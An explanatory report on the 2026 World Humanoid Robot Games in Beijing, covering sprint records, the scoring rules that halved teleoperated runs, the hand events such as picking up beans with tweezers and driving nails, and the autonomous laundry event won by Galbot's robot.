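# Humanoid robots' failures at practical tasks at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

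## What the Games tested and how practical events were scored

The World Humanoid Robot Games are a yearly competition in Beijing for humanoid robots. The robots race, jump, dance, fight and play football, and they also do practical tasks such as making beds and stocking shelves. The second Games ran from 22 to 26 August 2026, with some contests held earlier that month. Running got most of the attention. The best 100-metre time in 2025 was 21.50 seconds. In the 2026 final, a robot finished in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58.

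Gizmodo (2026) opened its report by contrasting the sprinters with robots that still struggle with jobs a child can do, such as picking up beans with tweezers or opening a jar. It gave no scores for either job, so the contrast is a judgement about the field, not a result from the Games. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, shares that judgement. He thinks the non-sporting events are the true test of whether humanoids are becoming useful, and that the hardest part of any chore is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

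Roboticists call this kind of work manipulation, which means moving or changing objects by grasping, pushing, folding or using a tool. Some robots do it with a two-jaw gripper, and others with a dexterous hand, which has several jointed fingers.

### The records and the programme

*Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) compares the best results of the two years. The table's human time for 1,500 metres comes from the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

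| Event | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | |

For events that the organisers split by size, these times are for large robots. The fastest small robot ran the 100 metres in 11.98 seconds, much slower than Bolt.

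The sprint record also fell twice during the Games, from 9.39 seconds to 8.86 on the Tuesday and 8.64 on the Wednesday, both times to the same model of robot, Tiangong Ultra, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Its maker is the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, also known as X-Humanoid. Reports can appear to name different winners for the same race because some give the robot's name and others the team's. The city government lists the 100-metre champion as Tianjiao Team, while People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists Tiangong Ultra.

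The 21.50 seconds in the 2025 column may be an adjusted time. The organising committee's rulebook for the first Games, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (世界人形机器人运动会组委会, 2025), required judges to multiply a runner's time by 0.8 if nobody was steering it, and to rank the teams on the result. If the 21.50 seconds was adjusted this way, the robot actually took about 26.9 seconds and the improvement is larger than it looks. In the high jump, judges measured the height of the lowest part of the body at the top of the jump, so a robot gains by folding up its legs.

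Four bodies host the Games, according to RoboCup's *WORLD HUMANOID ROBOT GAMES SHL*: the Beijing city government, the state broadcaster China Media Group, the World Robot Cooperation Organization, and the Asia-Pacific arm of RoboCup, the long-running robot football competition. The city also publishes many of the results, and most of the detailed reporting comes from Chinese state media. This matters when an official explains what a result means, but it is no reason to doubt a finishing time.

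The 2026 Games drew 666 teams and 2,056 robots from 16 countries, up from 280 teams and about 500 robots in 2025. The programme grew from 26 events to 51. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) divides these into 30 sports events and 21 practical events, which are built around a job and which the organisers call "scenario-based events". The 2025 Games had six practical events.

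The Beijing News report *第二届世界人形机器人运动会50个赛项确定* (陈, 2026) listed nine fields for the practical events: household cleaning, hotel service, industrial production, emergency rescue, library work, supermarket retail, office work, garden inspection and vehicle charging. Eight of the 21 practical events were hand events, which tested fine work with a robot hand, such as driving a screw with a power tool or plugging a cable into the right socket. Six events took place in real settings, including a hotel and a library. For others, the organisers built full-scale copies of workplaces inside the main venue, the National Speed Skating Oval.

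The jobs were long, as in two new events set in a supermarket and a factory. Gong Xiao of the organising committee explained both in 中国之声's *向上攀登、向下扎根！这届人形机器人运动会精彩纷呈* (2026), a state radio report. The supermarket event imitates a night shift. A robot reads a delivery slip, collects the goods from the shelves and takes them to a counter. It then patrols the shelves for gaps and fills them from a restocking box. Finally, it finds two items that customers have left in the wrong place and puts them back. Nobody resets the robot between jobs. Gong regards this as the real challenge, since the robot must judge for itself throughout whether the order is complete and where a stray item belongs.

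The factory event is based on an assembly line for engine cylinder heads. A robot carries four boxes of parts to shelves at different heights, sorts parts that arrive boxed, bagged, loose and bundled, and then pushes intake and exhaust valves into their holes, which requires millimetre accuracy. In 2026 one robot had to both carry the boxes and insert the valves. These were separate contests at the first Games, so a team could enter a strong robot for one and a precise robot for the other.

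### What counted as a humanoid

According to Roberts, entrants had to have a torso, two arms, two legs, an onboard power source and no trailing cables. But Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, reports that X-Humanoid entered TianYi 2.0, which has wheels instead of legs, in all the practical events. Its torso moves up and down between 130 and 165 centimetres so that it can reach both a towel rail and the bottom of a bedside cabinet.

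The 2025 rulebook required a robot to have a torso, upper limbs and two feet, but an exception in brackets allowed robots in practical events to have either feet or wheels. Practical robots were also exempt from a rule that the distance from a runner's centre of gravity to its soles be between 40 and 70 percent of its height. In all events, a robot had to be a single unit carrying its own energy supply, and the team could not put markers in the arena to guide it. Teams could build, buy or rent a robot. TianYi's presence in 2026 indicates that the organisers kept the exception for wheels.

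Because practical events allowed robots on wheels, a medal in one is no evidence that a two-legged robot can do the job. A wheeled base removes most of the problem of balance, so when a robot on wheels drops a towel, poor balance is unlikely to be the cause. X-Humanoid used a legged robot on the track and a wheeled one in the hotel, which suggests that its engineers do not yet think legs are worth the trouble indoors.

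### Who was in control

In an autonomous run, no person controls or helps the robot after the start. The alternative is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for example with a joystick or a sensor glove whose movements the robot's hand copies. On video, a teleoperated robot folding a shirt may look just like an autonomous one.

Under the 2025 rulebook, a robot counted as autonomous only if it did everything alone after a single start command, which the team had to send from a marked area. Anything semi-autonomous counted as remote control. In the practical events, operators worked outside the arena behind opaque walls two metres high, so they presumably had to steer using the robot's own cameras.

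In the 2026 practical events, teams could run their robots autonomously or by teleoperation, but teleoperation halved their points. Published accounts conflict on the rules for the sports. The city government's preview stated that all track events and other competitive events had to be fully autonomous, apart from the 100-metre and 400-metre hurdles, and Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) repeated this. Gizmodo reported that running, football, table tennis and dance required autonomy, but that teams could use remote control in weightlifting, kickboxing and the jumps.

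Gizmodo is right about kickboxing, at least. The Beijing Daily article *世界人形机器人运动会｜机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则* (2026), based on an interview with the event's technical delegate, lists three permitted control modes: remote, semi-autonomous and autonomous. Some fighters would copy the movements of a person in a motion-capture suit. The official statement is therefore too broad, because it does not hold for kickboxing.

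The exception for "hurdles" is real, but the word is a poor translation for these obstacle races, which include slopes, spiral steps, a crawling tunnel and a platform one metre high. 北京日报's *关注第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜全尺寸机器人将迎障碍赛复杂场景大考* (2026) describes how operators from one team, PNDbotics, planned to switch their robot between movement models by remote control at each obstacle. The robot could not yet recognise the obstacle and select a model itself.

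No one disputes that the flat races were autonomous. Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced in April that the 100 metres had become a fully autonomous event, and the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay followed in June, so no one was steering the robot that ran 8.64 seconds. *变大、变难、更好看！机器人足球赛迎来全新升级* (王, 夏 and 付, 2026) confirms that the football robots also play without remote control from start to finish. For weightlifting and the jumps, Gizmodo's account conflicts with the city's blanket statement. Gizmodo's seems likelier, though not certain, because jumpers could use either mode in 2025 and the city's statement is wrong about kickboxing.

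### How the judges arrived at a score

Tao's description of the household event is the most useful published account of scoring. Thirty-eight teams entered. A robot could earn up to 300 points: 75 for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. Judges deducted points when a robot collided with something, dropped an item or crossed a boundary.

The judges then multiplied the score by an autonomy coefficient, which was 1 for an autonomous run and 0.5 for a teleoperated one. If there was even one intervention, meaning that a person took over, reset or helped the robot, the whole run counted as teleoperated, including the work the robot had already done alone.

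Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that no robot loses points for mistakes.

- Robot A works alone, completes only part of the chores and earns 180 points. Its coefficient is 1, so it keeps all 180.
- A skilled operator steers robot B through every chore without a fault. It earns 300 points, and the judges halve them to 150.
- Robot C works alone and does better than A. Near the end it gets stuck, and a team member frees it. Its 240 points become 120.

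Robot A wins with only 60 percent of the points, although robot B completed every task. Robot C comes last, although it got further on its own than A did. Someone who saw only the ranking would probably guess wrong about which household was tidiest afterwards.

The rule also creates some odd incentives. A team whose robot gets stuck at 200 points should leave it alone, because a perfect finish with help is worth no more than 150. If the robot gets stuck at 60, the team should step in, because a raw score above 120 will then be worth more than 60. As Tao reports the rule, further help carries no extra penalty once someone has touched the robot. A low score from a teleoperated run could therefore come from a robot that did most of the work alone or from one that did hardly any.

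The 2025 rules penalized remote control and human help less. Scores were multiplied by 1.5 for autonomy and 1 for remote control, so an autonomous robot needed two-thirds of a teleoperated rival's points to tie, compared with half in 2026. A team in autonomous mode lost two points for sending its robot a second command. In the last round of the 2025 box-carrying contest, for example, a robot could earn 80 points for the task, or 120 after the autonomy multiplier, and a second command would have reduced that to 118. Under the 2026 household rule, such a command would have halved the score if the judges treated it as an intervention.

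It is unclear from the reports on 2026 whether judges applied the coefficient before or after subtracting penalties. In 2025 they applied it first, so a teleoperated robot lost as many points for a dropped object as an autonomous one did. If they subtract penalties first, the coefficient halves those too. A teleoperated robot with 240 points and 20 points of penalties would end with 100 under the 2025 method and 110 under the other. That difference could decide a close contest, but it hardly changes what a score means.

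The distribution of points shows which jobs the organisers expected to be hard. In the household event, the room with the wet laundry was worth the most. Laundry is a deformable object, meaning that it changes shape when handled, so a robot cannot rely on finding a sleeve where it was a second ago. The 2025 hotel-cleaning contest, in which robots put rubbish in a bin, followed the same pattern. An intact drinks can was worth 7 points and a crushed one 9. An intact water bottle was worth 9, while a crushed one or a plastic bag was worth 12. Opening the door to the room was worth 8.

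Judges scored quality as well as completion. Li Ziye, who ran the hotel event, told the organisers' news channel that finishing in time was not enough for a high score because neatness also counted. According to Xinhua, robots in the restaurant event had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if they were more than a minute out. That is a generous margin for a kitchen, but a robot could still complete a task without earning full marks, and a video of it closing the microwave door does not show whether it completed the task or how well it scored.

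The intervention rule is severe for long jobs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a household run consists of 40 actions and that a robot performs each one correctly 98 percent of the time. Its chance of completing all 40 without an error is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent. It would need help in more than half its runs unless it could notice and repair its own mistakes. Roberts singles out this ability as the hardest, and a contest with a single short task would barely test it.

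### What a medal shows

A medal shows how a team ranked, after weighting, among those that competed, not how much of the task its robot completed. In the 4×100-metre relay, for example, Zhang and colleagues report that Team Tiangong was the only team to complete the race and reach the final, so its gold reflects the other teams' failure to finish as much as its own performance. In a practical event, a teleoperated robot could take the gold if every autonomous robot finished below 150 points.

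For that reason, the control mode is the first thing to find out. The company Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events, and Zhang and colleagues report that its robots competed fully autonomously. Galbot's founder, Wang He, said the autonomous run in the home event took more than 20 minutes. This is some of the better evidence from the practical events, since it means a robot got through a long series of chores without help. Judging how well it did them would require its score out of 300.

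A medal won by teleoperation also has value, but mostly as evidence about the robot's body. It shows that the arms, hands and cameras are good enough for a person to do the job through them. In Tao's article, the industry analyst Liu Dingding argued that a robot has in effect lost the value it should have if someone still has to operate it at work. That goes a little far, because people would gladly work from a distance in some places, such as a burning building, but the objection holds for making hotel beds.

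The organisers claim more than the scoring can support. Liu Weiliang, deputy head of the city's economy and information technology bureau, told Xinhua that each completed task is in effect a trial run in a real-world scenario, and that performance on the field is itself evidence of commercial viability. AGILINK, a spin-off of the robot maker AgiBot, told Tao that a win in the hand events certifies what a product can do. But an employer buying a robot needs to know how often it fails over weeks of work, and a contest consists of one run or a handful.

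Under the 2025 rules, a team in a practical event had up to two attempts and chose which one counted. Its robots could also map the arena beforehand. The organisers of the 2026 Games again opened practice areas, this time for the practical events and obstacle races, and any registered team could book time in them. A high score may therefore reflect a robot's familiarity with one particular room. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Xinhua that with enough training data a robot can succeed close to 100 percent of the time in a controlled setting, but that its performance can fall sharply when the object or surroundings change.

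## Picking up beans with tweezers and other work for robot hands

The eight hand events were new in 2026. Robots worked at small tables, so they hardly had to move their bases, and each task had a five-minute limit. MANUS's *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that an average of 51 teams entered each event and between 7 and 17 reached each final. MANUS makes sensor gloves for controlling robot hands, and many of the teams used them. The finals were on 23 and 24 August, after preliminaries in the week before the opening.

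北京日报's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026) lists the winners but gives no winning score or time for any event. The few results in the last column of this table come from other runs.

| Event | What the robot had to do | Gold medal | Winning run | Other known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | Carry beans to a container with tweezers | AGILINK | Autonomous | Third place: 71 beans, teleoperated |
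| Powder | Spoon 20 grams of salt onto a scale | AGILINK | Autonomous | |
| Blocks | Build a structure from blocks | AGILINK | Autonomous | Preliminaries: a four-layer arch in just over three minutes, autonomous |
| Power tools | Drive screws with an electric screwdriver | Lingxin Qiaoshou | Autonomous | |
| Cables | Push a connector into its socket | AGILINK | Teleoperated | |
| Unboxing | Open boxes and packages | AGILINK | Teleoperated | |
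| Nails | Fix nails in a cork board | AGILINK | Teleoperated | |
| Bottles | Take the caps off bottles | AGILINK | Teleoperated | |

北京日报 reports that autonomous teams won the bean, powder, block and power tool events. MANUS reports that operators wearing its gloves won the other four with AGILINK's hand. MANUS has an interest in saying so, but its list is consistent with the newspaper's, since it covers exactly the events the newspaper leaves out.

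Judges halved teleoperated scores, so a teleoperated gold was a poor result for any autonomous robots in that event: even the best of them earned no more than half of the winner's original points. An autonomous gold shows less about how the two compare, since the winner only had to beat half of the best teleoperated score. It is unclear how judges applied the penalty in events where the fastest robot won.

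Most teams probably relied on human operators. Fang Hainan, marketing chief at the hand maker Inspire Robots, said in 中国证券报's *人形机器人“手”“脑”并进* (2026) that most of the hand events had to be done by teleoperation. The rules allowed both teleoperation and autonomous operation, so teleoperation cannot have been required. But more than a dozen teams used her company's products, and she would have known how they competed.

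AGILINK's seven golds came from more than one group of engineers. 紫牛新闻's *“积木搭建”、“粉末称重”、“镊子夹豆”……来看机器人如何“一手打天下”* (2026) credits the company's OmniHand with seven golds, four silvers and three bronzes. Fourteen medals from eight events means that several teams using the hand reached the podium. Its users included a joint team from Wuhan University and AgiBot. The result is better evidence about the hand, which is a production model, than about any single team's software.

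### Moving one bean

Robots in the bean event had five minutes to move as many beans as they could. According to 北京日报's *八大难题考验机器人指尖功夫* (2026), the beans were soybeans, which are smooth and roll easily, and only those that landed in the container counted. He Xuguo, co-founder of a company that entered nearly all the hand events, said a many-jointed robot has trouble just holding the tweezers.

Once the robot has the tweezers, it must complete six steps for each bean. Spectators can often tell which step went wrong from how the robot loses the bean.

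1. **Find the bean.** The robot, or its operator, must pick out one bean and judge its position, including its distance from the camera. Glare, flickering light and beans that touch each other all make this harder. When the estimate is wrong, the hand moves confidently to a spot beside the bean and closes on nothing.
2. **Bring the tips to it.** A robot calculates where its hand is from the angles of its joints. If the tweezers have shifted in its grip, the tips are not where the calculation puts them. The robot will then miss by about the same distance in the same direction each time. Misses that scatter in all directions suggest a shaking arm or poor vision.
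3. **Close the tips.** If one tip arrives early, it rolls the bean away before the other makes contact. If both arrive together but off centre, the bean shoots out from between them.
4. **Lift.** A poor grip may hold while the table supports the bean and fail when the support is gone. The bean drops from a height of a few millimetres.
5. **Carry.** A jerk of the arm or a slight loosening of the fingers drops the bean halfway. An operator who can't feel the bean may not notice, and will carry on to the container with empty tweezers.
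6. **Release.** The tips must be over the container before they open. A bean that hits the rim and bounces out doesn't count, though everything up to that point went well.

An autonomous robot also has to notice when its tweezers are empty and go back for a bean. A controller that only repeats its programme would open the empty tweezers over the container and waste several seconds.

### How far off centre the tips may be

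The third step leaves surprisingly little room for error, as some simple geometry shows. The numbers here are illustrative.

Picture the bean from above as a circle with a radius of 4 millimetres. Two pointed tips close on it from opposite sides along a straight line. If the line passes through the centre of the circle, each tip pushes straight into the bean. If the line misses the centre by a distance *d*, each tip meets the surface at a slant. The angle θ between the push and the direction to the centre follows from

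sin θ = *d* / *r*

where *r* is the radius. A tip that pushes with force *F* then presses into the bean with *F* cos θ and pushes along its surface with *F* sin θ. Friction can resist the sideways part up to μ*F* cos θ, where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that describes how well two surfaces grip each other. The bean therefore stays put only if

tan θ ≤ μ

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the largest permissible angle, called the friction angle, is 16.7 degrees. The tips can then miss the centre line by up to 4 × sin 16.7°, or about 1.15 millimetres, so they have to land in a strip 2.3 millimetres wide on a bean 8 millimetres across. The permissible miss shrinks to 0.78 millimetres on a more slippery bean with a coefficient of 0.2, and grows to 1.79 millimetres with rougher tips and a coefficient of 0.5.

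The force *F* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Squeezing harder therefore can't secure a bean gripped too far off centre and only makes it fly further. The bean shoots away from the robot if the tips close on its near side and back towards the robot if they close on its far side, so its direction shows which way the grip was off.

Strength hardly matters in the bean event. A 0.2-gram soybean weighs about 0.002 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, two well-centred tweezer tips can hold it still by pressing with 0.0033 newtons each, roughly the weight of a third of a gram. Any robot hand can supply that force, so the difficulty is getting the tips to the right place.

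Tweezers make this worse because a small rotation at the fingers becomes a larger movement at the tips. If the tips are 10 centimetres from the fingers, a turn of two-thirds of a degree moves them by 1.15 millimetres. A robot can position its palm perfectly and still lose the bean because the tweezers have rotated slightly between its fingers.

### From three beans to 71

In the preliminaries, a 北京日报 reporter watched Prime U, a wheeled robot with 60 independently controlled joints, attempt the event. He's company had entered the robot, and an operator named Yan Jiale steered it with sensors on his body. It moved three beans, or one every 100 seconds if it used the full five minutes. Photographs in Xinhua's *Highlights of 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing* (2026) show Yan and his team, Elite Squad, competing in the bean event again on 23 August, when the hand finals began. They had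 probably qualified, which would suggest that many other teams did no better.

Xuan Mingcui, a second-year automation student at Beijing Jiaotong University, did far better by remote control. Her team moved 33 beans in the preliminaries and 71 in the final about a week later, when it averaged one every 4.2 seconds. According to 北京日报, the team reviewed its first run, changed how the robot held the tweezers and adjusted its software. A firmer or better-angled grip keeps the tweezer tips where the operator expects them.

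Xuan's team placed third with 71 beans, and an autonomous team won. Because of the halving rule, it is unknown whether the winning robot moved more beans, or worked faster, than Xuan's remote-controlled one. If judges halved the count, Xuan's team finished with 35.5 points, and an autonomous robot that moved 40 beans would have ranked above it. Assuming the judges scored the event this way, at least one robot found, gripped and delivered dozens of beans without help.

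### What robots did best without an operator

The fullest account of how a team achieved an autonomous win is from the power tool event. Lingxin Qiaoshou's engineers, Wang Mohan and Chen Guodong, described three problems to 北京日报. The first was the venue's lighting, which flickered and changed in brightness. The team hadn't allowed for this, so its preliminary result was disappointing. After more training, the robot could do the job with the main lights off, using only its own lamp.

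Next, the robot had to fit the tip of the screwdriver into the recess in the screw head. The team got its positioning error below 0.1 millimetres, less than a tenth of the error allowed in the bean example. Finally, the robot had to stop turning at the right point. A person stops when the screw won't turn any further. The robot measured the twisting force and continuously adjusted it to avoid stripping the thread or leaving the screw loose. It also checked for crooked screws and tilted parts, and corrected them.

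This last solution replaces a sense of touch with one measurement. It works because tightening a screw is mechanically simple. Resistance rises, and the job is done when it reaches a certain level.

In powder weighing, a scale similarly gives the robot a measurement from outside its own body. The robot had to spoon salt from a container onto the scale until it held 20 grams, give or take half a gram, and the fastest robot won, according to 李 (2026), in *第二届世界人形机器人运动会丨多一勺少一勺都不行！看灵巧手机器人如何拿捏“20克”粉末称量*. Suppose a full spoon holds 3 grams. Six spoonfuls make 18 grams, and the robot then needs a partial one of between 1.5 and 2.5 grams. Holding the spoon at the wrong angle or pouring slightly too fast can put too much salt on the scale or spill some beside it. But the display shows the exact weight after every spoonful, so the robot can correct for a bad one with the next. Wang Shilong, the chief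 referee of the hand events, said that autonomous teams had exceeded expectations overall and singled out powder weighing as the event in which they had done especially well.

Block building is also easier to automate because the blocks are rigid and, in the preliminary run that 北京日报 describes, started in neat order. A robot from Shanghai Dianji University scanned the table, located each block and built its four-layer arch with more than a minute to spare. Identical blocks in a row also differ little in material, hardness or angle. Gong Xiao, deputy director of the China Software Testing Center, thought the autonomous robots did better than expected but told 中国证券报 that slight changes in these properties could still lead them to wrong decisions.

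### Nails, cables and caps

Three of the four events that teleoperated robots won involve pushing, prising or pulling against something that resists, and unboxing usually does too. The parts may also shift or bend while the robot works on them, as in cable connection. CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) describes that event as a test of vision, mechanical alignment and force control, and gives a cable at the wrong angle as an example of a small imperfection that could cause a robot problems. Voice of Nigeria's *Humanoid Robot Games Test Machines for Real-World Jobs* notes that the cables were flexible. A flexible cable can tug its connector sideways while the hand tries to push it straight in. If the connector enters at a slant, it jams, and pushing harder may bend a pin. A person feels the jam and wiggles the plug. A robot without that ability would slide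 the plug across the face of the socket, or keep pushing after the plug had stopped halfway in.

To open a bottle, a robot must hold it with one hand at least as firmly as the other twists or levers the cap, or the bottle will turn or tip over. Opening a package also involves parts that tear, fold or give way suddenly.

The best documented failure is in the nail event. Glickman (2026) reports in *I robot battono i record ma non piegano i panni*, an Italian translation of her article for *Nature*, that humanoids struggled to drive nails into a cork board even when people in gloves controlled their movements. She does not say how many robots tried or how many nails they drove in. AGILINK won the event using this kind of human control, so at least one robot presumably had some success.

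Cork is soft and should be one of the easier materials to nail, but the hand must still pass a large force through a small, hard object. Suppose a robot pushes a nail into the board with its fingertips, and the cork resists with 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms. If two fingertips grip the sides of the nail with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each must squeeze with 20 newtons to stop the nail sliding back between them. That is about 6,000 times the force needed to hold the bean. If the robot uses a hammer, the blow also tends to twist the handle out of its grip.

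Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Glickman that robots have trouble with tools because it is hard to build a hand as strong and coordinated as a human one. Grippers also struggle to make enough contact with a tool to apply the necessary force, she said. Human fingertips are soft, so they flatten against a handle and touch it over a wide patch, which resists twisting as well as sliding. A hard robot finger touches the handle at a few small points, and the handle can pivot around them.

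### Why a failure under remote control points to the hand

When a robot working alone bends a nail, it may have misjudged the nail's position, chosen a bad sequence of movements or failed to notice the nail tilting. Teleoperation rules out most of these explanations, because a human operator watches the nail and decides how to respond, with little or no input from the robot's planning software. If the nail still won't go in, the most likely causes are the hand itself and the operator's inability to feel what the hand is touching.

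People rely on touch more than they realise. When a nail starts to tilt, the person holding it feels a sideways push before seeing the angle change. MANUS says its glove tracks 25 kinds of hand movement to within about a millimetre, but doesn't mention any feedback that tells the operator how hard the robot is pressing. Without that feedback, the operator has to judge force by sight.

The argument has limits. A robot hand is not shaped exactly like the operator's, so software must translate each movement of the glove into movements of the robot's joints, and it may do this badly. The robot may also respond with a delay. Practice matters too, since Xuan's team more than doubled its bean count in a week, mostly by changing its technique. A failed run by an inexperienced operator is therefore weak evidence against the hand. The evidence is stronger if skilled operators with different hands fail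 in the same way. An experimenter could separate the remaining causes by giving the operator a glove that transmits force. If the nails then went in, the missing sense of touch had caused the failure. Otherwise, the hand was probably too weak or too hard.

### Joints, sensors and wear

Engineers measure a hand's mobility in degrees of freedom, the number of joints it can control independently. A human hand has about 25, and most of the more flexible robot hands now have 19 to 23, according to 北京日报's *机器人灵巧手这样练成“稳”与“准”* (2026). The article describes hands on display at the World Robot Conference, held about 40 kilometres from the Games in the same week. Some had motors only 6 millimetres wide, which leaves room in the palm for more joints. The lightest hands weighed less than 500 grams, and one could carry 5 kilograms.

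OmniHand won seven of the eight hand events, although engineers told 紫牛新闻 that it had fewer degrees of freedom than some of its rivals. Extra degrees of freedom let a hand take up more positions, but each one also adds a movement that the software or the operator has to control.

The specifications of touch sensors are improving quickly. Chen Shuting, chief scientist of the materials company Fulai, told 中国证券报 that the company fits more than 100 sensing points into the area of a fingertip, about the density of a human finger. The hand maker Zhaowei showed a model at the conference with several hundred on every finger. The sensors measure the strength and direction of a force so that the hand can tighten its grip before an object slips and loosen it before an egg breaks. But people in the industry told the newspaper that fitting sensors to the curved surfaces of a hand remains a serious engineering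 problem, particularly in small hands, which have little room for a dense array. The electronics must also distinguish a light touch from electrical noise.

Such sensors should help more with nails and cables than with beans. In the bean event, the fingers touch only the tweezers, so they can detect the bean only through a faint change in the force on the metal. If closing the tweezers takes 1 newton, the lightest grip that will hold the illustrative bean adds about a third of one percent. Prime U's result supports this to some extent, since its maker advertised soft, sensitive hands that could feel how hard they were pressing, yet the robot moved only three beans. For this task, a camera with a clear view of the tweezer tips would probably help more than a better fingertip.

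Robot hands also wear out. 中国证券报 reports that Chinese hands can now last for more than one million operations. At the pace of Xuan's team, a hand would pick up about 850 beans an hour and reach a million after about 1,170 hours, or seven months of eight-hour working days. Fang of Inspire Robots said that hands must last longer before using them for real work makes financial sense. The Wuhan University team reported that it trained for the powder event for more than three weeks, nearly every day from morning until late at night, without damaging or replacing its hand. That is encouraging for a contest, but factories need hands that last much longer than a few weeks.

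### Did robots meet their match in a bean?

Roberts called bean picking possibly the most exciting event of the Games. A Gizmodo article used it as an example of what robots still do badly. The article appeared on the third day, two days before 北京日报 published the list of winners, and a reader could easily take it to mean that robots had tried to pick up beans and failed.

Some robots more or less failed, since three beans in five minutes is a poor result even with a person in control. But the leading teams did far better, and the winning robot worked without a human operator. Their results are arguably more impressive than the sprint, because using a tool made for human fingers to pick up something as small and slippery as a soybean every few seconds takes a precision that running doesn't. The teleoperated robots needed that precision too, although a person did the seeing and judging for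 them.

Gizmodo's other example, opening a jar, is better supported. The closest event involved bottle caps. The best robot in that event needed an operator, and if the judges applied the usual coefficient, no autonomous robot scored more than half as much.

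## Washing, hanging and folding laundry

The household event was new in 2026. From 18 to 20 August, 38 teams competed at Habit@, a real smart apartment in Beijing with a living room, bedroom, bathroom and balcony. Each robot had 30 minutes. The fullest account is *我们可能低估了银河通用三块金牌的含金量* (2026), by a contributor to the technology site TMTPost, who writes that nobody had adapted the lighting, furniture or tools for robots.

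The run began in the living room, where the robot had to put away slippers, toys, a remote control, a wallet and fruit that lay on the floor and furniture. In the bedroom, it had to fold a T-shirt and a pair of jeans that lay on the bed and put them in the wardrobe. Finally, it had to load dirty clothes from a basket into a front-loading washing machine and hang clean ones up to dry. The clean clothes were presumably not the ones it had just loaded, because an ordinary wash takes longer than the whole run.

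At some point a voice announced that a parcel was outside the door and asked the robot to bring it in as soon as possible. Resuming the interrupted chore was harder than fetching the parcel, because the robot had to keep track of which chore it had left and how far it had got, for instance that half the dirty clothes were already in the machine. A robot whose software loses track may stand still, according to 雷峰网's *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*.

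### The winner's 305 points

TMTPost reports that Galbot's autonomous robot, G1, won with 305 points in 26 minutes and 12 seconds. G1 has two arms with grippers on a wheeled base, so it did the laundry without legs or dexterous hands.

The three chores add up to only 300 points, so G1's score of 305 must include points for the parcel or some bonus. TMTPost calls the score close to full marks, which suggests that G1 lost a few points, but without a breakdown the reason is unclear.

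Probably no one was steering the robots. 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌* (2026) reports that teams had to have their robots repeat their skills afterwards to rule out cheating, with up to five attempts. TMTPost adds that the robots did this without a network connection, which would have cut off a hidden operator. G1 passed with full marks on its first attempt. The check is less informative about reliability, because a robot that succeeds only half the time would have a 97 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

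Both articles praise Galbot at length and repeat the claim of a "100 percent" win rate from the headline of its press release, 美通社's *夺冠率100%！银河通用包揽家庭餐饮商超三大最难赛项金牌，霸榜人形机器人运动会！* (2026). Their specific figures probably come from the company. 北青网 also writes that G1 beat a field of 16 teams, not 38. 北京日报 reports 16 teams in the restaurant event, so 北青网 may have confused the two events. Alternatively, only 16 teams may have reached a final round in the apartment.

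Second place went to Qiyuan H1, a robot entered by Harbin Engineering University and the materials company Swancor. *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩* (赵, 2026) reports that the robot completed all the household tasks autonomously and ran its model on board, without a network connection. Seven master's students had worked on it, and the joint team had formed only three months before the Games. The article gives no score. It credits one of the team's two supervisors as a contributor, so it is largely the team's own account. If it is accurate, at least two robots completed every kind of chore without help.

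The reports don't give any other team's score or the number of autonomous runs. 雷峰网 observed that most teams chose teleoperation. One contestant told the site that losing half the points hurt, but was better than having the robot crash on the spot or wreck the kitchen. Li Keying, a student who competed in the emergency event, told 北京日报 that more teams ran autonomously than the year before.

Teleoperation halves a team's score, so it helps only if the robot would score less than half as much on its own as it would with an operator before the penalty. If most teams did choose teleoperation, most of them either expected their robots to do that badly on their own or were afraid of breaking something.

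### Why a shirt is harder than a box

A robot can describe a rigid box's position with three numbers and its rotation with three more. From those six, it can calculate where every corner is, including the corners it can't see. A shirt can't be described so briefly. A rough computer model might follow 400 points spread over the fabric, each with three coordinates, for a total of 1,200 numbers. The points can't move independently, because fabric barely stretches, but the robot still has to estimate far more than six values.

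The robot also has less visual information. A T-shirt has a front and a back panel, each with an outer and an inner face. A camera above a flat shirt sees one of these four faces, or a quarter of the surface. If the shirt is folded in half, the camera sees an eighth. If the shirt is crumpled, the camera sees scattered patches, and the robot must work out how they connect under the folds.

A robot's estimate of a garment's shape soon goes out of date. When a robot pulls a shirt by one corner, the shirt doesn't move as a whole the way a box would. Part of it follows and the rest drags behind or twists. How the shirt moves depends on the stiffness of the fabric, on friction and on folds that the camera can't see, so the robot has to look again after every move.

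Fabric also buckles when a robot pushes it. If a box is a centimetre too far to the left, the robot can nudge it back, but to move a sleeve the same distance it must take hold of the other side and pull.

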